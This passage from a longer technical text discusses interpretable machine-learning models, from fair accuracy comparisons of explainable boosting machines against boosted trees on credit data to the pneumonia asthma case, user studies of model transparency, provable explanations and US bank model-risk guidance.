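The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparsity helps. Jacob Drori's sparse story model, also from 2026, combines a sparse core with an ordinary output layer, which gives it a better balance of accuracy and simplicity than a fully sparse model. Even so, about 85% to 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable short rule for when they matter. Even when a weight has such a rule, the rule doesn't describe what the weight does in those cases.

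Barbiero and colleagues object that sparsity constrains how a model computes but not what its components mean. In a concept bottleneck, the concepts are named from the start, but it may be unclear how the network calculates each concept's score. A sparse transformer's calculation is visible, but someone has to work out afterwards what to call its components.

### The case for localised architectures

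Seet and colleagues would like the hardware itself to limit connections. They argue that fast links between processors make dense networks efficient to train, and that dense networks mix many features together. Slower links would force designers to do more of the computation within each node, using more complicated functions to make up for the reduced communication.

The case for using local hardware to make networks interpretable rests on a survey of possible hardware and an analogy with additive models and decision trees, which are easier to read because they limit interactions between features. The experimental evidence cited for it comes from Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which assigns each neuron a position and penalises long connections. This method made networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, but it was tested only on small tasks and in software. None of the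 cited results shows that local hardware would make a language model readable.

Seet and colleagues cite the brain as a precedent for local hardware that works well, but they concede that it is not interpretable in the same sense. They attribute this to neurons computing functions that do not match the mathematics people use to describe them. Their own proposal could create the same problem, because it moves complexity from the connections into the nodes. A designer would still have to limit what each node computes so that readers could understand how a decision was made as well as where.

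## Measuring what the constraints cost in accuracy

For most of the constraints described so far, researchers have measured the loss in accuracy separately. Sign constraints, for example, lowered AUC by 0.1% to 2.4% in Koklev's credit models. But a lender choosing a model needs to know how much worse the finished, readable model predicts than the best model it could have used instead. A careless comparison can easily hide that gap or show one that doesn't exist.

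### Running a fair comparison

For the loan model, a fair comparison has six steps:

1. Give both models the same features and the same loans. If analysts spend a month engineering features for one model, the other should get them too.
2. Set aside the most recent year of loans until the last step.
3. Split the older loans at random into training and test sets, several times, and keep all records of one borrower on the same side. Use the same splits for both models.
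4. Tune both models using only the training data, with the same number of candidate settings and similar computing time.
5. On each split, subtract one model's score from the other's. Report the average difference and its uncertainty, both for ranking (AUC) and for the probabilities (Brier score and calibration).
6. Retrain both models on all the older loans and test them once on the recent ones.

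AUC alone is not enough to measure accuracy because it depends only on how the model ranks borrowers. If a model doubled every borrower's log-odds, the AUC would stay the same, but a predicted risk of 10% would become 1.2%. A lender that set interest rates from those probabilities could lose money.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for tabular data, shows how much work the third and fourth steps can take. For most models, it tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, then chose between them by eight-fold cross-validation, which trains on seven eighths of the training data, scores the model on the remaining eighth, and repeats until every eighth has been used for scoring. It repeated all this on 30 train–test splits for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows, and on 9 for larger ones. When it used a single validation set to choose settings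 instead, every model's performance looked much worse, and the ranking shifted towards models that already average many smaller models.

Their results for German Credit, the dataset of 1,000 credit cases, show what tuning can do to a comparison. These are the AUCs of an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and LightGBM:

| Settings | EBM | LightGBM | LightGBM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.790 | 0.771 | −0.019 |
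| Tuned | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.010 |
| Weighted average of several tuned versions | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.009 |

The readable model scores better than LightGBM with default settings but worse than LightGBM after tuning. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.02, so this dataset is too small to settle which model is better.

A single split can mislead in either direction. Suppose a lender compares two models on five splits and gets these AUCs (the numbers are invented):

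| Split | Black box | Readable model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.795 | 0.789 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.786 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 0.802 | 0.795 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.785 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.790 | 0.009 |
| Average | 0.793 | 0.789 | 0.004 |

If the lender had used only split 2, it would think the readable model was better, and if it had used only split 5, it would report a drop in score more than twice the average. The standard error of the average difference is 0.0024 when calculated from the five differences, but 0.0042 when the two columns are treated as unrelated. Pairing reduces the error because a hard test set tends to lower both scores. The 95% interval from the paired differences runs from −0.003 to 0.011, and it is somewhat too narrow because the splits share many of the same loans. The lender can rule out a large drop in score, but there may be no drop at all.

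### The Rashomon argument

Rudin and colleagues think designers should not expect interpretability constraints to reduce accuracy, and write that there is no scientific evidence of a general tradeoff between the two. They argue in part that a team that can read its model notices faulty data and badly chosen features, fixes them, and ends up with a more accurate model. This gain is plausible but hard to measure, because benchmarks hold the data constant and so can't capture it. Rudin and colleagues do accept that making a model very small nearly always reduces its accuracy somewhat.

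The other part is statistical. Leo Breiman, a statistician, observed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set collects those models. If F is the family of all models under consideration and ε is a small tolerance, then:

Rashomon set = all models f in F with loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in F + ε

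Rudin and colleagues cite work by Semenova and others showing that when many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is more likely to be interpretable. They think this may explain why simple models do so well on tabular data with meaningful features. COMPAS, for example, seems to be no more accurate than a decision tree that uses only a few features.

Noise is one condition that makes the set large. Suppose chance flips a fraction ρ of yes-or-no outcomes. A model that would otherwise be wrong in a fraction e of cases is now wrong in:

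ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

Suppose a complex model has an error of 5% and a readable one has an error of 9%. If chance flips 30% of the outcomes, their errors rise to 32% and 33.6%, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1.6. The readable model now belongs to the set of models within 2 points of the best. Loan data are noisy in roughly this way, because many defaults follow an illness or a layoff that nobody could have foreseen from the application.

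How much accuracy the constraints lose also depends on the amount of data. A flexible model has more to estimate, so with data on only a few loans it may do no better than a constrained one. With more data, the flexible model's estimates improve, but the constrained model still can't represent the patterns its constraints exclude.

The argument does not guarantee that an accurate, readable model exists for any particular dataset. A large Rashomon set could consist of thousands of slightly different neural networks, none of them readable. Even if a readable model is in the set, finding it may take too much computation, as Rudin and colleagues acknowledge.

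### When complex interactions carry signal

Other researchers expect a tradeoff between interpretability and accuracy on some data. The survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says that more complex models can be more accurate when the true function is complex, the data cover the range of each feature well, and there are enough data to fit such a model.

The constraints most obviously reduce accuracy when the data contain interactions among three or more features. Such interactions made XGBoost clearly more accurate than GAMI-Net in one of Hu and colleagues' simulations, and there are signs of the same problem in real data. *NODE-GAM* (2021) compared additive models with an unconstrained neural network called NODE on six datasets of more than 500,000 rows each. NODE was substantially more accurate than all the additive models on two of them, Higgs (particle collisions) and Year (the release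 years of songs), which suggests that both contain important higher-order interactions.

Leaving out an interaction increases a model's total error by a larger proportion when the data has less noise. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best additive model of their product x₁x₂ has a mean squared error of 1/144, or about 0.007, before noise is added. This raises the total error by only 0.7% if the noise variance is 1, but nearly quadruples it if the variance is 0.0025.

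So the two positions are compatible, and they disagree largely about how often real tabular datasets combine complex interactions with little noise. Rudin and colleagues themselves recommend additive models for data with at most pairwise interactions, and decision trees for categorical data with more complicated interactions.

### What the benchmarks found

An early comparison favoured the readable models. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) tested additive models on ten datasets from fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance. EBMs and XGBoost with shallow trees did best on average, but the average AUCs of the four best types differed by less than 0.2%.

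*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven generalized additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. The alternatives were linear or logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost, an ordinary neural network and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Half the datasets were yes-or-no tasks and half were regression, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026). The comparison used cross-validation and an extensive search for settings, with 68,500 model runs in total. The additive models had competitive accuracy, and Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data.

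That conclusion means only that black boxes aren't always more accurate than interpretable models. They could still be more accurate on average. The datasets also include COMPAS, HELOC, bank marketing, strokes and customer churn, which all involve noisy outcomes about people. For such data, the Rashomon argument implies that interpretability constraints should reduce accuracy only slightly.

Decision trees and short lists of rules may lose more accuracy than additive models do. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate than trees and rule lists, though the difference was limited.

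TabArena gives a wider view, with 51 datasets that its team chose by hand from 1,053. It rates models by Elo, a system borrowed from chess, and sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000. The ratings predict how often model A will beat model B on a dataset:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so Erickson and colleagues also report the percentage by which the lowest error on each dataset is below a model's error, averaged over the datasets. The last column shows this gap for the tuned and averaged versions.

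| Model | Elo, default | Elo, tuned | Elo, tuned and averaged | Average gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 7.6% |
| TabPFNv2 | 1317 | 1346 | 1414 | 8.3% |
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 6.4% |

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM score the same. After tuning and averaging, LightGBM leads by 240 points and should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. Averaging also makes the EBM harder to interpret. A weighted average of several EBMs' log-odds is still a sum of curves and surfaces, but it may contain many more surfaces than any single EBM. A weighted average of their probabilities is no longer exactly a sum.

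TabPFN, the pretrained network that TabDistill uses to nominate interactions, belongs to a newer group of competing models called tabular foundation models. TabPFNv2's rating understates its strength because it can't handle tables with more than 10,000 training rows, and Erickson and colleagues gave it the score of a default random forest wherever it couldn't run.

These models have since moved ahead. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the leaderboard in June 2026, TabPFN-3 had a rating of 1673 with default settings, LightGBM 1433, the EBM 1272 and linear models 962. These ratings imply that the EBM loses to TabPFN-3 on about 91% of datasets and to LightGBM on 72%, but beats a linear model on 86%. The EBM's deficit to LightGBM shrank from 240 to 161 points, but that doesn't prove that EBMs improved, because Elo ratings also depend on which other models are in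 the pool.

For a large lender, boosted trees may still be a more important comparison than foundation models. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets and found that openly available foundation models do well with up to 100,000 training rows. It also found that tuned traditional methods beat them on larger tables and on grouped data, such as several records for each borrower.

Additive models can do better than the EBM's rating suggests. Dimitriadis and colleagues built one from splines, which are smooth or piecewise straight curves, and tested it on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models on regression and 7th of 32 on classification, even though they did not tune its settings. However, it fits a surface for every pair of features, or up to 190 surfaces for 20 features, so a high rank doesn't mean that people can interpret the model.

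### How the cost varies between datasets

The averages hide large differences. These are some of TabArena's results for tuned and averaged models. Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for RMSE, the typical size of an error. The last column shows the best result from any single type of model, tuned or not.

| Dataset | Measure | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
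| HELOC credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Taiwan credit cards | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Give Me Some Credit | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Polish bankruptcy | AUC | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Concrete strength | RMSE | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
| Miami house prices | RMSE | 17,554 | 9,823 | 7,961 | 7,711 |
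| Noise from an aircraft wing section | RMSE | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Protein structure | RMSE | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

On the three consumer credit datasets, the EBM's AUC is at most 0.002 below LightGBM's. A gap of 0.002 means that, in 1,000 pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, LightGBM would rank about two more pairs correctly. The EBM improves on logistic regression by 0.013 to 0.039, so a lender that moves from a linear model to an EBM gets nearly all the available accuracy. Averaging hardly matters here either, since the EBM's default settings come within 0.001 of these scores. The EBM also matches or slightly beats LightGBM at predicting diabetes, customer churn and medical insurance costs.

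The accuracy loss is much larger for several physical measurements and for house prices. The EBM's error exceeds LightGBM's by 23% on Miami houses, 25% on proteins and 33% on wing noise. On proteins, it achieves about half of LightGBM's improvement over a linear model. Laboratory measurements probably contain less noise than loan outcomes, so interactions the EBM can't represent account for more of the remaining error. House prices depend on location, which takes two features, latitude and longitude. If an extra room adds more value in some neighbourhoods than others, the model needs a three-way interaction.

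The type of data is only a rough guide, though. Coupon acceptance is a noisy human decision, yet the EBM trails LightGBM by 0.038. Acceptance may depend on combinations of features, such as the type of coupon, the time of day and who else is in the car. Concrete strength is a physical measurement, but the gap is only 4%.

The measured loss in accuracy also depends on which model the designer compares against. On the Polish bankruptcy dataset, the EBM beats LightGBM, so before foundation models a designer could have concluded that the constraints did not reduce accuracy. TabPFNv2 then reached an AUC of 0.981, which cut the share of pairs of bankrupt and solvent companies ranked in the wrong order from 3.6% to 1.9%. A lender that measured this loss a few years ago should therefore measure it again against current models.

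### When new cases differ from old ones

TabArena includes only datasets for which a random split is appropriate, so its results don't cover cases such as a lender whose future applicants will differ from past ones. Constraints may help in such cases. To test this, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a connected region from the middle of each dataset, trained models on the rest and tested them on that region. They used a search algorithm to choose regions that a simpler model predicted poorly.

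They compared their additive model with LightGBM on 22 regression datasets, using R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. Both did worse in the missing regions than on ordinary test data, but LightGBM's R² fell by 0.25 more on average, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.49. Two datasets account for more than half of that difference, and the median difference is 0.12. Still, the additive model had the smaller drop on 18 of the 22 datasets, probably because its curves continue smoothly across a gap, while a boosted tree fills the gap with flat steps.

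For a lender, the missing region might be borrowers with high incomes and high LTVs whom it has rarely approved. The test doesn't cover a recession that changes how strongly a given LTV affects default. It also leaves out datasets on which both models failed completely in the missing region. The result gives a lender a reason to carry out the sixth step of the comparison but can't replace that step.

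### Rules written by coding language models

Language models that write code offer another way to reduce the cost. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* describes CLIPPER, which asks a language model to write short rules, such as "credit score below 640 and LTV above 90%". It works in rounds:

1. Draw a sample of 100 training cases, favouring those that the existing rules get wrong.
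2. Ask the language model for one rule, written as a small Python function.
3. Apply the rule to all the training data and give it a weight of approximately ½ ln(p/q), where p and q are the weighted shares of all cases that are covered positives and covered negatives.
4. Raise the weights of the cases that the rules still get wrong, and repeat.

If a rule covers defaulters who make up 12% of the total weight and other borrowers who make up 3%, its own weight is ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. The finished program no longer needs the language model. It makes a prediction by adding up the weights of the rules that apply, plus a constant, and checking the sign of the total. The typical rule set had about 5 to 14 rules, few enough for a person to check.

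The researchers compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, an older algorithm that builds rules by a systematic search but otherwise works in the same way. When both used the same samples from 1,200 training cases, CLIPPER's average error across seven datasets was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%. The gain seems to come from the language model's background knowledge, since CLIPPER did worse when codes replaced the feature names. CLIPPER's advantage is greatest when data are scarce. SLIPPER can also search all the training data instead of samples, and with 2,000 cases that version was slightly more accurate than CLIPPER, even when CLIPPER received extra statistics.

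This makes short rule sets a better option than they were, especially for small datasets and for text, where CLIPPER beat the older rule learners by wide margins. But those tests compared CLIPPER with other rule learners, and a lender can't infer from a gain of 0.9 points over SLIPPER how far CLIPPER is from LightGBM or TabPFN-3. Foundation models are also strongest on small tables. Rules do have one advantage over an EBM, which is that a single rule can combine three or more conditions. The coupon data would therefore be good for testing CLIPPER against boosted trees, with the same splits and a full tuning budget for both.

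## Checking that people can use the finished model

A lender that gives up some accuracy for a readable model should check that its staff can actually read it. Software can test whether a model satisfies its constraints, but it can't test whether people understand the result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that designers control only things like the number of features and the display, and have to judge interpretability by what users can do. For the loan model, the two kinds of test might look like this:

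| Goal | Test on the model | Test on loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Few effects | Count the curves and heatmaps | Predict the model's output for ten new borrowers |
| Risk never rises with the credit score | Check the whole curve | Find a curve that a tester has secretly reversed |
| Main effects and interactions stay separate | Calculate the clarity sum | Say how much a higher LTV adds for a borrower with a weak score |
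| Effects fit expert knowledge | Compare each direction with the agreed sign | Pick out borrowers whose predictions are badly wrong |

A model can pass every test in the middle column and still fail the tests in the last column. For example, the child-welfare model was a plain linear regression, but its features confused the screeners.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of experts catching a dangerous pattern in a readable model began in the mid-1990s. Several institutions were testing whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

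Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals had probably admitted these patients immediately. Caruana and colleagues add that such patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

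A hospital that followed the rule would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had also received that care.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have looked safe because doctors treated them aggressively. The team chose logistic regression instead, where it could change the weight on asthma.

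Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 46 main effects and 10 pairwise interactions on 14,199 patients from the project, 10.9% of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model was at least as accurate on these data. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care, and they recommend investigating before anyone edits those effects.

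The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had apparently considered those rates normal and recorded them as zero, the value entered for 91% of patients.

The doctors based their explanation for the asthma pattern on experience, and testing it by withholding care at random would be unethical. The researchers who read the 2015 model already knew about the asthma pattern, so the case doesn't show how often a new reader would notice one like it among 56 plots.

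### What editing one effect does to the others

Someone editing the model can set the asthma effect to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because the model is a sum, neither edit changes any other effect. Caruana and colleagues also centre each effect on zero, so removing one does not shift the average score.

Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and the effect is −0.45 for them and +0.05 for everyone else, so that it averages zero. Removing the effect raises the log-odds of a patient with asthma by 0.45, so a predicted risk of 5% becomes 7.6%. Everyone else's log-odds fall by 0.05. The average log-odds stay the same, though the average probability may move slightly.

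Setting the asthma effect to zero gives patients with asthma the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, although their risk without hospital care is much higher. If the editor instead raises the effect to +0.50, the average log-odds rise by 0.095. Whether to subtract that increase from the model's constant depends on whether the model should predict deaths under past care or deaths without that care. The data contain little information about patients with asthma who stayed at home, so experts have to supply the new value for the effect.

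Editing one effect can also leave part of the problem in place. In the pneumonia data, wheezing and chronic lung disease tend to accompany asthma, so their curves may also reflect some of the benefit of intensive care. An interaction that involves asthma could reflect some of it too. The editor should check all of these curves and interactions.

Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse. Caruana and colleagues warn that when designers add or remove a feature and retrain, the curves of correlated features change. The curve for wheezing might then wrongly lower the predicted risk, as the asthma curve did, and the error would be harder to recognise.

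A lender could face the same problem with borrowers four months behind on payments, who may look safer than those three months behind because collection agencies have already pursued them. If the lender redraws that part of the curve, accuracy on past loans may fall, because the test loans contain the same pattern. It should record why it made the edit, so that a later analyst doesn't reverse the change to improve the AUC.

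### Experiments with visible and hidden models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether simple models with visible workings help ordinary people. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in all four groups for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

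In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate|

A low simulation error means the participant understands how the model behaves. A low deviation means the participant follows its predictions, which helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong.

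To make the model err, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. The second experiment repeated the first with prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people.

| Question | First experiment (1,250 people) | Second experiment (750 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Who predicted the model best? | The group with two visible features (p < 0.001) | The same group (p < 0.001) |
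| Did that group follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments than the group with eight hidden features? | No significant difference (p = 0.50) | No significant difference (p = 0.63) |
| Who corrected the model less on the odd apartment? | People who saw the coefficients (p = 0.003) | People who saw the coefficients (p < 0.001) |

People who could see that the model added $350,000 per bathroom were less likely to correct it when that rule gave an absurd price. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than those without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. The group with eight visible coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices.

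The later experiments suggest that people had too much to look at. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see its coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients essentially disappeared.

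The participants were members of the public who worked for a flat fee and saw coefficients rather than curves. The finding about mistakes is also based on only two unusual apartments. Loan officers who assess borrowers every day might notice more mistakes. But the results are strong evidence against assuming that people will find a model's errors just because they can see how it works.

A lender can run a similar test with its own officers and past loans whose outcomes it knows. It could randomly assign half the officers to see the curves and half to see only the predictions. It could also include a few loans with deliberate errors, such as an LTV of 9.5% where the true figure is 95%. Officers should write down their own estimates before seeing the model's predictions, and they should know how accurate the model usually is. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), researchers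 showed participants an additive model of bike rentals and told them that its average error was about 80 rentals.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

Even officers who read every curve correctly may draw the wrong conclusion, because another model with different curves might predict just as well. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, demonstrate this with simulated data in which the outcome is:

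y = 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin(x₆) + noise

Another feature, x₃, does not appear in this formula, but x₅ is almost exactly x₃². The term x₅³ is therefore almost the same as x₃⁶, and a curve for x₃ can replace the one for x₅. They trained neural additive models on both sets of features:

| Features | Typical error (RMSE) | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₅ and x₆ | 0.528 | ±0.012 |
| x₁, x₃ and x₆ | 0.539 | ±0.009 |

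Even a perfect model would have an error of 0.5, so the two models are nearly equal. But someone who saw only the second model would think that x₃ affects y directly and might never ask about x₅.

Some designers add a training penalty on correlation between curves, which pushes the model towards a single, more stable solution. But if two features are identical, the choice between them is arbitrary, so a curve that reappears in every training run may still be the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several good models instead of one. A lender could show its loan officers five nearly equally accurate versions and mark the parts of each curve where all five match.

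Agreement still wouldn't prove that a curve matches reality. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86 and falls above 100. Caruana and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, since few patients were that old. They think the jump at 67 may be real, perhaps because retirement changes people's activity or insurance. The jump at 86 could reflect different treatment or a quirk of the model. They drew error bars from 100 versions of the model trained on resampled data, and they recommend retraining on new patients. These checks could show whether a jump is stable, but finding its cause would require other evidence.

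### Explanations with a guarantee

A refused applicant may want to know which facts were enough to cause the refusal. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values, if kept fixed, guarantee the same decision however the other features vary within an agreed range. The full set of features always meets this condition, so the useful explanation is the smallest set that does.

Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees an ordinary neural network's prediction can take a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of features, and each check is itself a hard computational problem. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) show in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that the task is much easier when each feature has its own curve, because the features' worst-case effects can be added together.

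Suppose an applicant's risk score is 0.85 above the cut-off for refusal. For each feature, a program calculates how far the score could fall if that feature alone changed within the agreed range:

| Feature | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|
| Credit score | 0.70 |
| LTV | 0.40 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.30 |
| Age of the loan application | 0.10 |

The last three can lower the total by at most 0.80, which is less than 0.85, so the credit score alone guarantees the refusal, and no smaller explanation exists. A common method goes through the features in order and drops each one if the rest still guarantee the decision. It would drop the credit score first and then have to keep both LTV and the debt-to-income ratio, which makes the explanation twice as long as necessary.

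Bassan and colleagues' algorithm narrows down the largest fall for each curve until it can rank the features. It then finds the cut-off in the ranking by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about five checks for 20 features. Ranking adds further checks, which can run in parallel on small networks. These extra checks are probably why the follow-up paper describes the total as linear in the number of features.

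The calculation has to cover the whole curve. If a lender plots a neural network's curve at only a few points, it may miss a narrow dip between them that would reverse the decision. For an explainable boosting machine without interactions, the lender could avoid this by reading the lowest step in each range directly.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that when features interact, finding the smallest sufficient explanation can be as hard as for an unrestricted network, even if no interaction involves more than some fixed number of features. The theorem does not state that pairwise interactions are enough to cause this, so it leaves open whether the problem is this hard for GAMI-Net.

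The difficulty arises because one feature can appear in several terms. In their example, x₂ can be 0 or 1 and belongs to two interactions:

| x₂ | First interaction | Second interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is positive either way, so the decision doesn't change. Adding the worst value of each interaction gives −4, but that total is impossible because x₂ would have to be 0 in one interaction and 1 in the other. To find the exact answer, a program has to consider the terms together.

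Refaeli and colleagues offer two solutions. A designer can accept the cautious calculation, which treats each term separately and always gives valid explanations, though they may include more features than necessary. Or the designer can limit how much the interactions overlap, which makes an exact search practical. In tests on nine benchmarks, both approaches produced smaller explanations than the usual one-by-one method. A lender that needs such guarantees therefore has another reason to keep few interactions and to avoid using the credit score in all of them.

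### What bank reviewers look for

Banks have their own procedure for checking models before use. Sudjianto and Zhang wrote their recipe partly to meet a US standard called conceptual soundness. The standard comes from SR 11-7, guidance that two bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued in 2011. Under this guidance, reviewers should assess the quality of a model's design and construction (OCC, 2011). They should examine the evidence for the chosen methods and variables, compare alternatives, and test whether small changes in the inputs cause unexpectedly large changes in the output.

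Sudjianto and Zhang add the more specific requirement that feature effects agree with business knowledge. For example, a reviewer should be able to confirm that a lower credit score raises the predicted risk of default. They considered the lack of any such check a major obstacle to using neural networks for credit.

Under the 2011 guidance, banks should also track overrides after approving a model. These are cases in which staff ignore or change the model's output. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, suggest that the model needs revision. For a readable model, this record is also a long-term test of whether officers can catch its mistakes, and it takes little extra work.

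On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still asks for conceptual soundness, but says that evaluating the theory behind some models may not be practical. For these, it suggests other assessments, such as "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models. It does not require built-in interpretability, so a bank could try to satisfy it with a black-box model, post-hoc explanations and benchmarks.

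The new guidance is also explicitly non-binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew a handbook, quoted by Sudjianto and Zhang, that told examiners to check whether banks' ratings of AI models took explainability into account. The regulatory case for their recipe is therefore weaker than it was in 2021.

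The April guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Later in the year, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for examining them and confirmed that the April principles still apply to other AI models. The April guidance therefore applies to a credit model such as GAMI-Net or an explainable boosting machine.

### Using the star template in a review

Reviewers can use Sudjianto and Zhang's four-star template as a list of constraints to ask about. But the stars rate types of model, so a reviewer should replace them with measurements of the model under review, such as the number of effects or the largest violation of a sign constraint.

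The overall scores are harder to defend, because Sudjianto and Zhang support them with neither a user study nor a test of whether different raters agree. The template gives linear regressions four stars both locally and globally, but in the apartment experiments people predicted the outputs of the visible two-feature regression well and those of the visible eight-feature regression badly.

A bank could test agreement by asking two validators to rate the same 20 models independently. Some of their ratings would match by chance, so it should use a measure that allows for this, such as Cohen's kappa:

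κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the validators agree on 14 of the 20 models and chance alone would produce agreement on 8, κ is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The bank would then need clearer definitions of the stars. Even perfect agreement would show only that the validators apply the template consistently. To find out whether a four-star model is easier to use than a three-star one, the bank would have to give both to loan officers and compare the officers' simulation errors and the mistakes they catch with each.
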